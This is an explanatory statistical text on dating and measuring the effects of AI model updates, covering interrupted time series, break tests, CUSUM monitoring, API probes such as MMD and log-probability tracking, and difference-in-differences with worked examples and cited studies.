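A new filter or system prompt should change refusals on the day it takes effect, so a jump is the natural way to model its effect. If users gradually learn to reword their requests, the slope will then change too. Complaints may rise sharply after an announcement and then die down, and a model with only a jump and a change in slope fits that pattern poorly.

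Segmented regression can miss a real change that is temporary. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) fitted segmented regressions to the language of preprint abstracts, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the interruption. The word "delve", which ChatGPT was known for overusing, rose sharply after 2022 and then fell again, but the estimated change in its slope was negative and not statistically significant. To catch such temporary changes, they also extended the pre-release trend line through 2023 and 2024 and measured the average gap between it and the actual frequencies.

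### Regression discontinuity in time

Some economists approach the same problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who narrowly passed or failed a scholarship exam. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the scholarship. If the cutoff is a date, the design is called a regression discontinuity in time. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, warn that this version loses much of what makes the original design convincing.

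A researcher studying the effect of passing an exam can get more data by finding more students close to the pass mark, but a researcher studying an update usually has to add days further from it, which leaves more room for other causes. Even 10,000 requests on the day before the update and 10,000 on the day after don't solve this problem, because all the requests on one day share that day's news, outages and promotions. Analysts who use a long window often fit a curve to the trend, and a flexible curve can bend near the update and produce a false jump in the estimate.

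When the cutoff is an exam score, researchers can check for manipulation by looking for an unusual number of students just above the pass mark. No such check exists when the cutoff is a date, because time passes evenly, but people may still change their behaviour around it. When a company announces a new model, enthusiasts arrive on the first day to test it with trick questions, and others put off difficult tasks until it is released. Hausman and Rapson suggest leaving out the days closest to the date to see whether the result holds. They also recommend trying different window lengths and trend shapes, and running placebo tests, which repeat the analysis on dates when nothing happened.

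Their paper also distinguishes immediate from lasting effects. If today's outcome depends partly on yesterday's, the jump on the first day may be only part of the eventual change. Retention is a likely example, because people who leave after an update are still gone the next day.

### CausalImpact and trends that can change

Segmented regression assumes that the earlier trend was a straight line and would have stayed one. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, drop that assumption. Their method, which Google researchers developed to measure the effect of advertising and released as the software package CausalImpact, builds the projection from separate components:

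Y_t = trend_t + season_t + β·x_t + e_t

trend_(t+1) = trend_t + slope_t + random change

slope_(t+1) = slope_t + random change

The random changes let the trend bend. If both were always zero, the trend would be the straight line of segmented regression. The seasonal component adds an effect for each day of the week, and the seven effects sum to roughly zero. The last component, β·x_t, uses other series that moved with the outcome before the update and that the update could not have affected.

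An analyst may have dozens of candidates for these other series. The method initially assumes that most of them probably contribute nothing, revises that assumption using data from before the update, and averages over many combinations of series rather than choosing one. It then simulates many courses the outcome could have taken without the update and subtracts each from the observed outcome, which gives a range of plausible effects for each day.

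The range widens as the days pass because the trend could have drifted further. This accounts for uncertainty that the fixed line of a segmented regression leaves out, but the range gradually becomes too wide to be informative. In a simulated example by Brodersen and colleagues, the update had a real effect, but about five months later the 95% range for its cumulative effect included zero. They note that a freely changing slope suits short forecasts but can give implausibly wide ranges in long ones, and they offer an alternative in which the slope tends to return to a long-run average.

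The analyst still chooses the model's components, and that choice can affect the estimate as much as the data do. For the invented assistant, a trend with a slope projects an average of about 4.6%. A trend without a slope, whose level can drift but not in any set direction, would project roughly the rate of the last few days before the update, 4.3%, and the estimated effect would be 2.7 points.

The other series can also bias the estimate if the update affects them. People may take refused requests to a rival chatbot and raise its refusal rate. An analyst who based the projection on the rival's refusals would then project too high a rate and underestimate the update's effect.

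### GPT-5 and the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI community

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses an interrupted time series to study the public reaction to a model update on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum of more than 75,000 members for people in romantic relationships with AI companions, mostly on ChatGPT. The interruption was the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The researchers collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments and computed daily sentiment and the share of each day's texts in each of four topic groups. They scored sentiment with a list of words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal and dominance (how much control it conveys).

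The segmented model for each outcome included a jump and a change in slope at the release. The immediate jumps in sentiment were small. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day before the release and fell by 0.00033 a day after it, a change in slope of −0.0005 a day. After 60 days, that change would put the forum's valence about 0.03 below its projected course, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominance had been rising by 0.00004 a day and fell by 0.00015 a day after the release.

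The topics changed more visibly. Posts reacting to model changes immediately became more common, and their share of the discussion then grew by about 0.09 percentage points a day, compared with 0.004 before the release. Posts sharing pictures and creative prompts declined, with a Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) of −0.76 in the paper's main text and −0.69 in its appendix. Cohen's d here compares the whole period before the release with the whole period after it, so it combines any immediate jump with the trends on both sides, although the appendix describes these figures as immediate changes.

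The paper gives no standard errors for the slopes and mentions no correction for autocorrelation, so it is hard to tell how much of the slopes chance could explain. The way the researchers collected the posts could also have affected the trend. Reddit let them retrieve up to 1,000 of the highest-scoring posts and 1,000 of the newest, and they added other posts by users they had found. They collected the data between October and December 2025, so popular posts probably make up a larger share of the earlier sample than of the later one. If popular posts tend to be happier, sentiment would appear to fall even if the forum's mood had not changed.

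OpenAI also made other changes when it released GPT-5 on August 7. It removed GPT-4o, on which many members had built their companions, from ChatGPT's menu with little warning. It also introduced a router that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer. The interruption therefore combines these three changes. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users within a week, and in September it began to send some sensitive conversations to different models. A slope that the researchers estimated over several months includes the reaction to all of these changes.

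Their topic data suggest that these later changes mattered. The 62 threads about model changes affecting companions had somewhat lower valence than the rest of the forum (d = −0.31). The difference was larger for the 89 threads about refusals and safety guardrails (d = −0.91) and largest for the 60 threads about automatic rerouting to safety models (d = −1.12). Filters and routing may therefore have contributed more to the decline in mood than GPT-5's weights did.

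Lee and colleagues argue that because discussion of model changes jumped at the release, the release probably also caused the other changes over time. The jump is good evidence that members noticed the release, but it is little help in explaining why sentiment drifted downwards over the following months. The interviews in the same paper are more direct evidence on that question, but the paper attributes the complaint that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity to only two of the 13 participants.

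### 350 regressions on news headlines

Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, used the same kind of regression on a far larger scale. They measured 175 features of grammar and content, such as the frequency of pronouns, in 451 million headlines and links from 26,212 news sites between September 2016 and June 2023. For each feature, they ran one regression with the release of ChatGPT as the interruption and one with the release of Microsoft Copilot, for a total of 350 regressions. They chose not to correct for autocorrelation because of the time and memory required.

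Brogly and McElroy ran a placebo test using the dates of earlier models that could hardly have influenced journalists, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which the public could not use. Of the 104 headline features that seemed to change course after ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 also seemed to change after one of the earlier models. They discarded those 91 and concluded that language models may have had only a limited effect on headlines.

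Uncorrected autocorrelation and nonlinear trends are two likely reasons for so many false alarms. The placebo test is also flawed, because its regressions appear to have used all 708 days of data, so the period "after Gopher" includes the months after ChatGPT's release. A real change in late 2022 could then show up as a change in slope after December 2021. Ending the series before ChatGPT's release would have avoided this.

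The 13 remaining features are also weak evidence. Testing each feature twice at the 5% level should produce 9 to 17 features with at least one false alarm, even if nothing happened and the standard errors were correct. Several of the 13 had p-values below 0.001, which would normally rule out chance, but uncorrected autocorrelation distorts p-values.

Hubarava and Ineichen handled the same problems more carefully in their study of 638,937 preprints. They used Newey–West standard errors that allowed for correlation over six months, and they adjusted their results for the number of features they tested. Longer words and flatter sentence structures still stood out in all four collections they examined. However, they avoid attributing individual changes to language models, because correcting for autocorrelation cannot rule out another cause that began at about the same time.

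## How can an update be detected and dated when nobody announced it?

An interrupted time series analysis requires the date of the update. When a provider changes a system silently, an analyst has to find that date in the data, and the search can produce false alarms. Analysts can look for a break in deployment data, or they can send the system the same probes every day and compare the answers.

### Searching a series for its most likely break

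Suppose a developer has 85 days of refusal rates and suspects that the average changed at some point. The developer can try each day in turn. For a break after day k, an F statistic measures how much better two averages fit the series than one:

F(k) = (S_0 − S_k) / (S_k / (n − 2))

Here n is the number of days and S_0 is the sum of squared deviations from a single average. S_k is the same sum with separate averages for the days up to k and the days after k. In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F over all candidate dates, which statisticians now call sup-F. The date with the largest F is also the best estimate of when the change happened.

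Candidate dates near either end of the series leave too few days on one side, so analysts usually exclude about the first and last 15%. If the developer requires at least 13 days on each side, 60 candidates remain.

For one date chosen in advance, F exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a developer picks the most striking of 60 dates and tests it as if it had been the only candidate, F exceeds 3.84 in about one in three series without a break, more than six times the intended rate. If the 60 tests were independent, at least one would exceed 3.84 in 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%, of such series. The actual rate is lower because tests for nearby dates overlap. For example, tests for a break after day 40 and after day 41 compare almost the same days.

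Donald Andrews worked out how large sup-F can get by chance in 1993. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, shows how the 5% critical value rises with the range of dates searched:

| Dates searched | Critical value for a change in one average |
|---|---|
| One date, chosen in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 10% of the series | 5.65 |
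| Middle 60% | 8.28 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 |

The developer's 60 dates cover the middle 70%, so the right critical value is 8.68. To be significant, the change in the average must be about 2.9 standard errors instead of 2. To have the same chance of detecting a real change as someone who knew the date, the developer needs up to 1.8 times as much data. Dividing the 5% level by 60 would raise the critical value to about 11.2, which is stricter than necessary because it treats the dates as independent.

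Andrews's critical values assume a series without a trend. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the values also perform poorly when the explanatory variables are very persistent or when the size of the random variation changes over time. Usage data can have both problems. Analysts often model today's refusal rate with yesterday's, which is persistent, and rates are noisier on quiet weekends because there are fewer requests. O'Reilly and Whelan recommend a "wild bootstrap". In this method, the analyst fits a model without a break, randomly flips the signs of its errors, rebuilds the series and computes sup-F again. Repeating this many times gives a critical value suited to that series.

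### Several breaks, and a monitor that runs every day

A search for a single break in a series can miss a temporary change. From January 10 to February 4, 2026, OpenAI used a shorter thinking time on the "Extended" setting. If answers returned to normal afterwards, no single date would divide the series into a good period and a bad one.

In the late 1990s, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. The analyst first computes the sum of squared deviations for every possible stretch of days of at least a minimum length. An algorithm combines these stretches to find the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on, without trying every combination from scratch. The analyst then tests whether each extra break improves the fit by more than chance would, again using critical values that allow for the search. With a minimum length of 13 days, the method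 could not separate two updates to a hosted model released 12 days apart.

These methods look back over a finished series. To notice a change soon after it happens, an analyst can use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. A chart that watches for increases adds up each day's excess over the normal level:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (Y_t − μ)/σ − 0.5)

A CUSUM chart can detect an unannounced update by keeping a running sum of how far each day's refusal rate is above its normal average. Each day, it measures that difference in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to the sum, which resets to zero if it becomes negative. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back to zero while nothing has changed. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and passes a common alarm level of 5 after about ten days.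 When nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 900 days if the days are independent, compared with about once in 20 days for an ordinary 5% test run on each new day. The last day the sum was zero before the alarm gives a rough date for the change.

Autocorrelation makes a CUSUM chart raise alarms more often. The chart also needs a reliable estimate of the normal level, which is hard to get for a system that changes every few weeks.

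### Using one set of data to find the date and another to test it

An analyst can avoid the higher critical value by finding the date in one set of data and testing it in another. The developer might search for a break among a random half of users, then test that date among the other half using the critical value of 3.84. This removes false alarms caused by the particular requests in the first half. But an outage or a news story affects both halves on the same day, so it can produce the same false break in each.

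Developers can get a candidate date from user complaints rather than from their own logs. Claude users' negative reports rose sharply on August 29, 2025, the day of Anthropic's load-balancing change. A developer could then have tested that date against their own error logs. But complaints often come late, and in this case the routing error had begun on August 5, more than three weeks earlier.

The developer should therefore decide in advance how many days around the proposed date to search. If complaints point to the middle tenth of an 85-day series, about eight dates remain to be searched and the critical value is 5.65. The advantage disappears if the developer looks at the logs first and then finds complaints that fit, since users of a popular chatbot complain almost every day.

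Even a well-dated break in refusals could come from users asking different questions. Probes remove that possibility by keeping the questions fixed.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one changed answer proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers from two systems, or from one system at two times. They count how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position, and combine the averages into a distance called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

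MMD = (match among old answers) + (match among new answers) − 2 × (match between old and new)

Suppose two old answers match at 20% of positions on average, two new answers also match at 20%, but an old and a new answer match at only 18%. The MMD is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.04. To see whether chance could explain this, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recomputes the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

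Gao and colleagues simulated changes such as watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It did much worse when the only change was storing the weights at half precision. It could detect fine-tuning on code using prompts about Wikipedia articles, so the prompts don't have to match the subject of the update.

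Tests in summer 2024 covered 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider. All served versions of Meta's Llama, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the method much weaker on smaller quantised models. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the same as guessing with a 5% false alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, and these were right about half the time, no better than chance.

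The MMD also shrinks quickly when only some requests reach the changed system. If a share s of requests reaches it, the MMD is s² times its full value. At the peak of Anthropic's routing error, when s was 16%, the MMD would have been 2.6% of its full value. With sticky routing, probes from one account might never have reached the faulty servers.

### Cheaper probes

Some APIs return the model's log probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers instead of the text. They send the letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods.

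They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the MMD test. Hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 with their method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with MMD. The method's weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned.

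Most of the same researchers then developed a method that needs only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely token, but tiny variations in computation can tip a tie either way. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

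Each check sends five such prompts three times each. If two answers to a prompt are evenly tied, all three responses would match by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best text-only rival scored 0.61 at that price. The method found no usable prompts on 22% of the 131 endpoints tried. Tied prompts differ from model to model, so an analyst may have to search for new ones after each change.

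*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every model, which avoids searching for suitable prompts for each one. Each check takes 800 short requests, and the system combines evidence across checks using a method designed to account for repeated testing. In controlled trials, it detected changes in model family, version, serving software and quantisation at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

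Other recent tests suit particular situations. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test for models with public weights, in which an auditor uses a trusted local copy to check how likely the API's tokens are. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools, which could change without a test of its prose detecting it.

### What a changed probe establishes

A probe can show that something changed, but not which part of the system changed or whether users were affected. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, so the model itself may not have changed.

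Providers rarely confirm suspected changes. The log-probability study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The study of tied prompts found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, showing that the provider Together AI had redirected an old Mistral model to a different one. Without more confirmations, we don't know how many of the other alarms were false.

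A detected change may also be too small to matter. A single step of fine-tuning can alter the log probabilities after the letter "x" without making any answer noticeably worse. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two providers' versions of a model explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test.

Probes can also miss changes that users notice. A probe sent through an API is weak evidence about a chatbot with its own system prompt, and a general prompt will not trigger a filter for biology questions. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise known test prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

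Probes are useful for dating updates. An analyst can use the date from a probe as the interruption in a series of refusals or ratings. Because the probe did not depend on users' requests, the analyst can test for a change at that date with the ordinary critical value.

### Three steps in autumn 2024

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. For each answer, they computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and measured its distance from the model's average embedding for that question over the whole period.

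The plots showed abrupt, lasting steps on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the last matched a known update. Between October 2 and 3, the alias "gpt-4o" moved from OpenAI's May 2024 checkpoint to its August one, and the October 2 step appeared only in GPT-4o's answers. The method found a real update on the right date in the right model, which is a useful check on it.

The September 3 step is harder to explain because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Anthropic and OpenAI could have changed their systems on the same day, but a change in the study's own software seems at least as likely. The researchers had pinned Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a dated checkpoint, yet its answers changed too. The study's Perplexity endpoint also switched to a different model name that day. The step was prominent in questions about predictions and exit polls but not in questions about the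 election process, which would fit a change in the wording of some questions. Cen and colleagues do not identify a cause for this step or the one on September 24.

Their measure can also miss a change. If a model gives one answer for the first half of the period and another for the second, both are equally far from the average. An update around September 17, the middle of the study, could therefore produce almost no step in the measure. Comparing every answer with those from the first week would avoid this. The researchers also found that cutting answers off after 128 tokens made many of the models with internet access look more stable than they were, because those models had only restated the question by then.

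### A decline without an attributed cause

In *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (PLOS One), Wiese (2026) used far fewer prompts but measured whether the answers were correct. Wiese registered the analysis plan in advance and sent 240 fixed prompts to three models in each of ten weekly rounds, for 7,200 answers in total. The prompts covered factual questions, reasoning, summaries, formatting, code and safety. Three people scored correctness from 0 to 5 without knowing which model had written each answer.

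Wiese looked for breaks using PELT, an algorithm that adds a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a fixed penalty. The plan allowed at most three breaks, at least two weeks apart. Model A's scores stayed stable and Model B's improved. Model C's scores declined, with a break in week 6 and the largest drop in week 7, when they were 0.85 standard deviations lower. Stricter rating over time is unlikely to explain a drop in Model C alone, because it would probably have lowered Model A's scores too.

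The evidence on safety is much weaker. Model C's refusal rate reportedly rose from 5% in week 4 to 6% in week 7 and returned to 5% in week 10. With 40 safety prompts a week, one extra refusal would raise the rate by 2.5 points, so a one-point change is too small to mean anything.

Wiese declined to say why Model C got worse, writing that any attribution "would be purely speculative" without the provider's update records. That caution is justified, but the paper describes the three models only in general terms, so readers will find it hard to compare the decline with a provider's release notes or with other users' logs from the same weeks.

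## What does a comparison group add?

A comparison group helps separate the effect of an update from the effects of other events around the same time. If a news story or an outage raises refusals in the week of an update, an analyst who projects from a single series will attribute the whole rise to the update. Users who kept the old version went through the same week, so difference-in-differences uses the change among them to estimate how refusals would have changed among updated users without the update.

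Suppose the provider of the invented assistant let some customers stay on a pinned snapshot. Those customers sent 2,000 requests a day, and the refusal rate on their requests also rose.

| Refusal rate (invented) | 30 days before | 30 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated users | 4.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 points |
| Customers on the pinned snapshot | 3.0% | 4.2% | +1.2 points |
| Gap between the groups | 1.0 points | 2.8 points | +1.8 points |

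If the updated users' rate would also have risen by 1.2 points without the update, the counterfactual c is 4.0 + 1.2 = 5.2%. The estimated effect of the update is then 7.0 − 5.2 = 1.8 points. The two groups did not have to start at the same rate, because the subtraction removes any constant gap between them.

The interrupted time series estimate of 2.4 points is higher because it subtracts only the 0.6 points that the earlier trend would have added. If the pinned customers' refusals had been rising at the same pace, the other 0.6 points of their increase came from something else that happened at the same time as the update and affected both groups. The interrupted time series estimate includes those points in the update's effect.

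### The equation and its assumption

Analysts usually write the method as a regression:

Y_gt = a_g + l_t + d·D_gt + e_gt

Y_gt is the refusal rate of group g in period t. The term a_g is a constant for each group, l_t is a constant for each period, and e_gt is everything else. D_gt is 1 if group g has the update in period t and 0 otherwise, so d is the effect of the update. Economists call this a two-way fixed-effects model. With two groups, U (updated) and P (pinned), and two periods, 0 and 1, the changes are as follows, leaving out e_gt:

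Updated users: (a_U + l_1 + d) − (a_U + l_0) = (l_1 − l_0) + d

Pinned customers: (a_P + l_1) − (a_P + l_0) = l_1 − l_0

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves d. This works because the equation gives both groups the same l_t, which is the assumption of parallel trends. Without that assumption, the subtraction gives

estimate = effect on updated users + (B_U − B_P)

where B_U is the change the updated users would have had on the old version, and B_P is the change the pinned customers did have. Parallel trends makes B_U − B_P zero. The analyst therefore does not have to assume that the groups are alike or that nothing else happened, only that everything else would have moved both groups by the same amount. Nobody can observe B_U, so the assumption remains untestable. The estimate also applies only to the users who got the update, and pinned customers might respond differently.

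The meaning of "the same amount" depends on the scale. The pinned customers' refusals rose by 1.2 points, or 40%. If the shared causes multiply refusals instead of adding to them, c is 4.0 × 1.4 = 5.6% and the effect is 1.4 points. An analyst can't tell from the four averages which version is right, and so should choose the scale before seeing the result.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared weekly posts on the programming site Stack Overflow, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, with posts on four sites that the launch should have affected less. Two were mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The other two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative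 to the other sites, and the gap grew to about 25% within six months. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), so their sites may have lost posts too, which would make the estimate too small.

### Choosing the comparison group

An analyst studying a hosted model has five main candidates.

| Comparison group | Causes the subtraction removes | Causes it leaves | How switching distorts it |
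|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on a pinned snapshot | News, seasons, provider-wide changes to filters and servers | Shocks specific to one group's applications | Customers who dislike the update move to the snapshot |
| Direct API users, if only the app changed | New weights that reached both channels | School holidays and new features that affect only the app | Frustrated app users move to the API |
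| Users of the same model on another cloud platform | New weights released on every platform | Changes to one platform's servers or customers | Companies redirect requests when one platform fails |
| Regions or plans updated later | Provider-wide changes | Local news, price changes for one plan | People subscribe or use a VPN to get the update early |
| Users of other providers' models | News and seasons that affect all chatbots | The provider's other changes and its rivals' updates | Users take refused requests to a rival |

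A pinned snapshot is usually the closest match, but using it can change the estimand. Suppose the provider of the invented assistant tightened a filter for all customers on the day of the release, and this filter caused the shared shock of 0.6 points. Subtracting the snapshot's change would remove the filter's effect, leaving 1.8 points. An analyst who wanted the effect of the whole release, including the filter, would be wrong to report that figure, and the single series' estimate of 2.4 points would be closer.

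Even a little switching between groups can ruin the comparison. Suppose users who send 200 of the assistant's 10,000 daily requests move to the pinned snapshot. Their requests are borderline, so the new version would refuse 30% of them and the snapshot refuses 20%. The updated group's refusal rate falls from 7.0% to 6.5%, the pinned group's rises from 4.2% to 5.6%, and the estimated effect of the update drops from 1.8 percentage points to −0.1. Keeping users in the group they belonged to before the update reduces this bias.

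Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, used the API as a comparison for the web version of xAI's Grok. They asked both to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. Between late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's average rating on the web rose from 33.2 to 71.0, while its rating through the API stayed at 24.8. The difference-in-differences estimate is 37.8 points. The prompts were fixed, and the unchanged API rating makes it unlikely that new weights had reached both channels.

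A difference in averages can still describe such a change poorly. The web ratings first ranged from 10 to 92 and later from 70 to 75, so they became more consistent as well as higher on average. By February 2026, the web average for a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had fallen from 71.7 to 5.5, while the API average stayed at about 75. Of the 15 web answers, 13 were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42, which Scarso and colleagues interpret as a breakdown rather than a new judgement.

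The same model on another cloud platform can be a good comparison for studying a fault on the provider's own servers, such as Anthropic's routing error of 2025, which barely affected Amazon Bedrock. A constant small difference between the platforms' answers does not bias the comparison, but an update to one platform's serving software during the study can.

Regions that get an update later are attractive comparison groups because their users have the same product and will eventually get the same update. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses this approach to study an AI tool on the petition site Change.org. In countries with the tool, the wording of petitions changed, but petitions were no more successful. Users on different plans also get updates at different times. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's web search to paying subscribers on October 31,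 2024, to free users with accounts on December 16, and to people without accounts on February 5, 2025.

That last step left no ChatGPT users without search, so Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, compared 945 American households that had used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. Relative to the Gemini households, the ChatGPT households added 0.117 ChatGPT sessions a week after February 5. Their use of conventional search engines did not change on average, but the margin of error was about 3.7 searches a week in either direction. ChatGPT households that had searched little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. An update to Gemini in the same months could have biased all of these estimates by changing the comparison households' behavior.

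When prompts are fixed, comparing a model with its rivals helps remove the effect of the news. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to five chatbots twice a day. When Mistral moved its chatbot to a new system on September 27, the average length of its comments nearly tripled, from 30.8 to 89.5. The researchers also measured how far its scores were from the average of the other four chatbots on the same day. For hypothetical reforms, that distance was 0.75 both before and after the switch. This suggests that these judgements did not change, but the measure ignores direction, so Mistral's scores could have moved from one side of the average to the other.

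### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A government order produced the most informative recent comparison of this kind. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later a US export control directive forced it to suspend access for all customers until July 1. Most users went back to the older Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied the effect on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Claude Code can record which model helped write a change, and Hua used these records to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a project accepted, or "merged", a pull request within seven days. The regression had a constant for each developer and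 one for each calendar day, and the main estimate averaged the periods before and after the suspension.

The merge rate was 1.4 points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The return of Fable 5 makes this design stronger than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, because a rival cause would have to affect only Fable 5 users, begin around June 12 and end around July 1. However, two other changes complicate the comparison. Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and subscribers could initially use only half of their weekly limit on Fable 5.

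Many developers also did not go back to Fable 5, which appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests in the first three days but in only 27% after access returned. The estimate of 1.4 points is therefore the effect of having access to the model rather than using it. Adjusting for actual use gives 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The result is weak evidence that Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8. The merge rate for these developers' pull requests was already 92.7% before the release, so it could rise by at most 7.3 percentage points. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge mostly shows that a developer considered the work finished.

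The choice of comparison group mattered even more for the amount of work. Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension, while a sample of the comparison developers went from 6.5 to 4.1. The difference-in-differences is (5.0 − 4.8) − (4.1 − 6.5) = 2.6 pull requests a day, which would imply that losing a better model made developers much more productive. Hua considers this estimate unreliable and links the comparison group's decline to how it was sampled. Developers selected because they were busy at one time tend to be less busy later.

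### Rollouts in stages

When a provider releases an update in stages, users still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group. The two-way equation also treats users who already have the update as a comparison group, which can produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose, in a separate example, that an early group gets an update in week 2 and a late group gets it in week 3. The update raises refusals by one point in a group's first week with it and by three points in the second, and nothing else changes.

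| Refusal rate (invented) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Late group | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The update raised refusals every time a group had it, by an average of (1 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 1.7 points. Yet fitting the two-way equation to these six numbers gives d = 0. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the two-way estimate is a weighted average of all the possible two-by-two comparisons. There are two here, with equal weight:

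Weeks 1 to 2, early group against late group: (6 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 1

Weeks 2 to 3, late group against early group: (6 − 5) − (8 − 6) = −1

The comparison for weeks 2 to 3 treats the early group as unaffected, although the update is still raising its refusal rate. If the early group had reached 9% in week 3, the estimate would have been −0.5, even though every true effect is positive. If the effect had been a constant one point, both comparisons would have given the right answer. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of the coding tool Cursor, calls comparisons with already treated groups "forbidden comparisons".

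Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method in 2021 that avoids them. It estimates a separate effect for each group and period:

ATT(g,t) = (Y_g,t − Y_g,g−1) − (Y_C,t − Y_C,g−1)

ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated, g is the period in which a group gets the update, g − 1 is the period just before, and C is the set of users who still do not have the update in period t. The analyst then averages these effects in whatever way suits the question.

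For the early group in week 2, the method correctly estimates an effect of one point. It gives no estimate for week 3, because everyone has the update by then. If the provider had kept a third group on the old version, and that group's refusal rate had stayed at 5%, the method would have recovered all three effects. A provider that wants to measure a staged release therefore needs to keep some users on the old version until the end.

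In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of method mattered in practice. They measured monthly pull requests by developers at a software company who began using AI coding tools at different times.

| Method | Estimated increase | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| One constant per developer, one shift after the company told staff to double output | 42% | Yes |
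| Constants for each developer and each month | 22% | Yes |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 18% | No |

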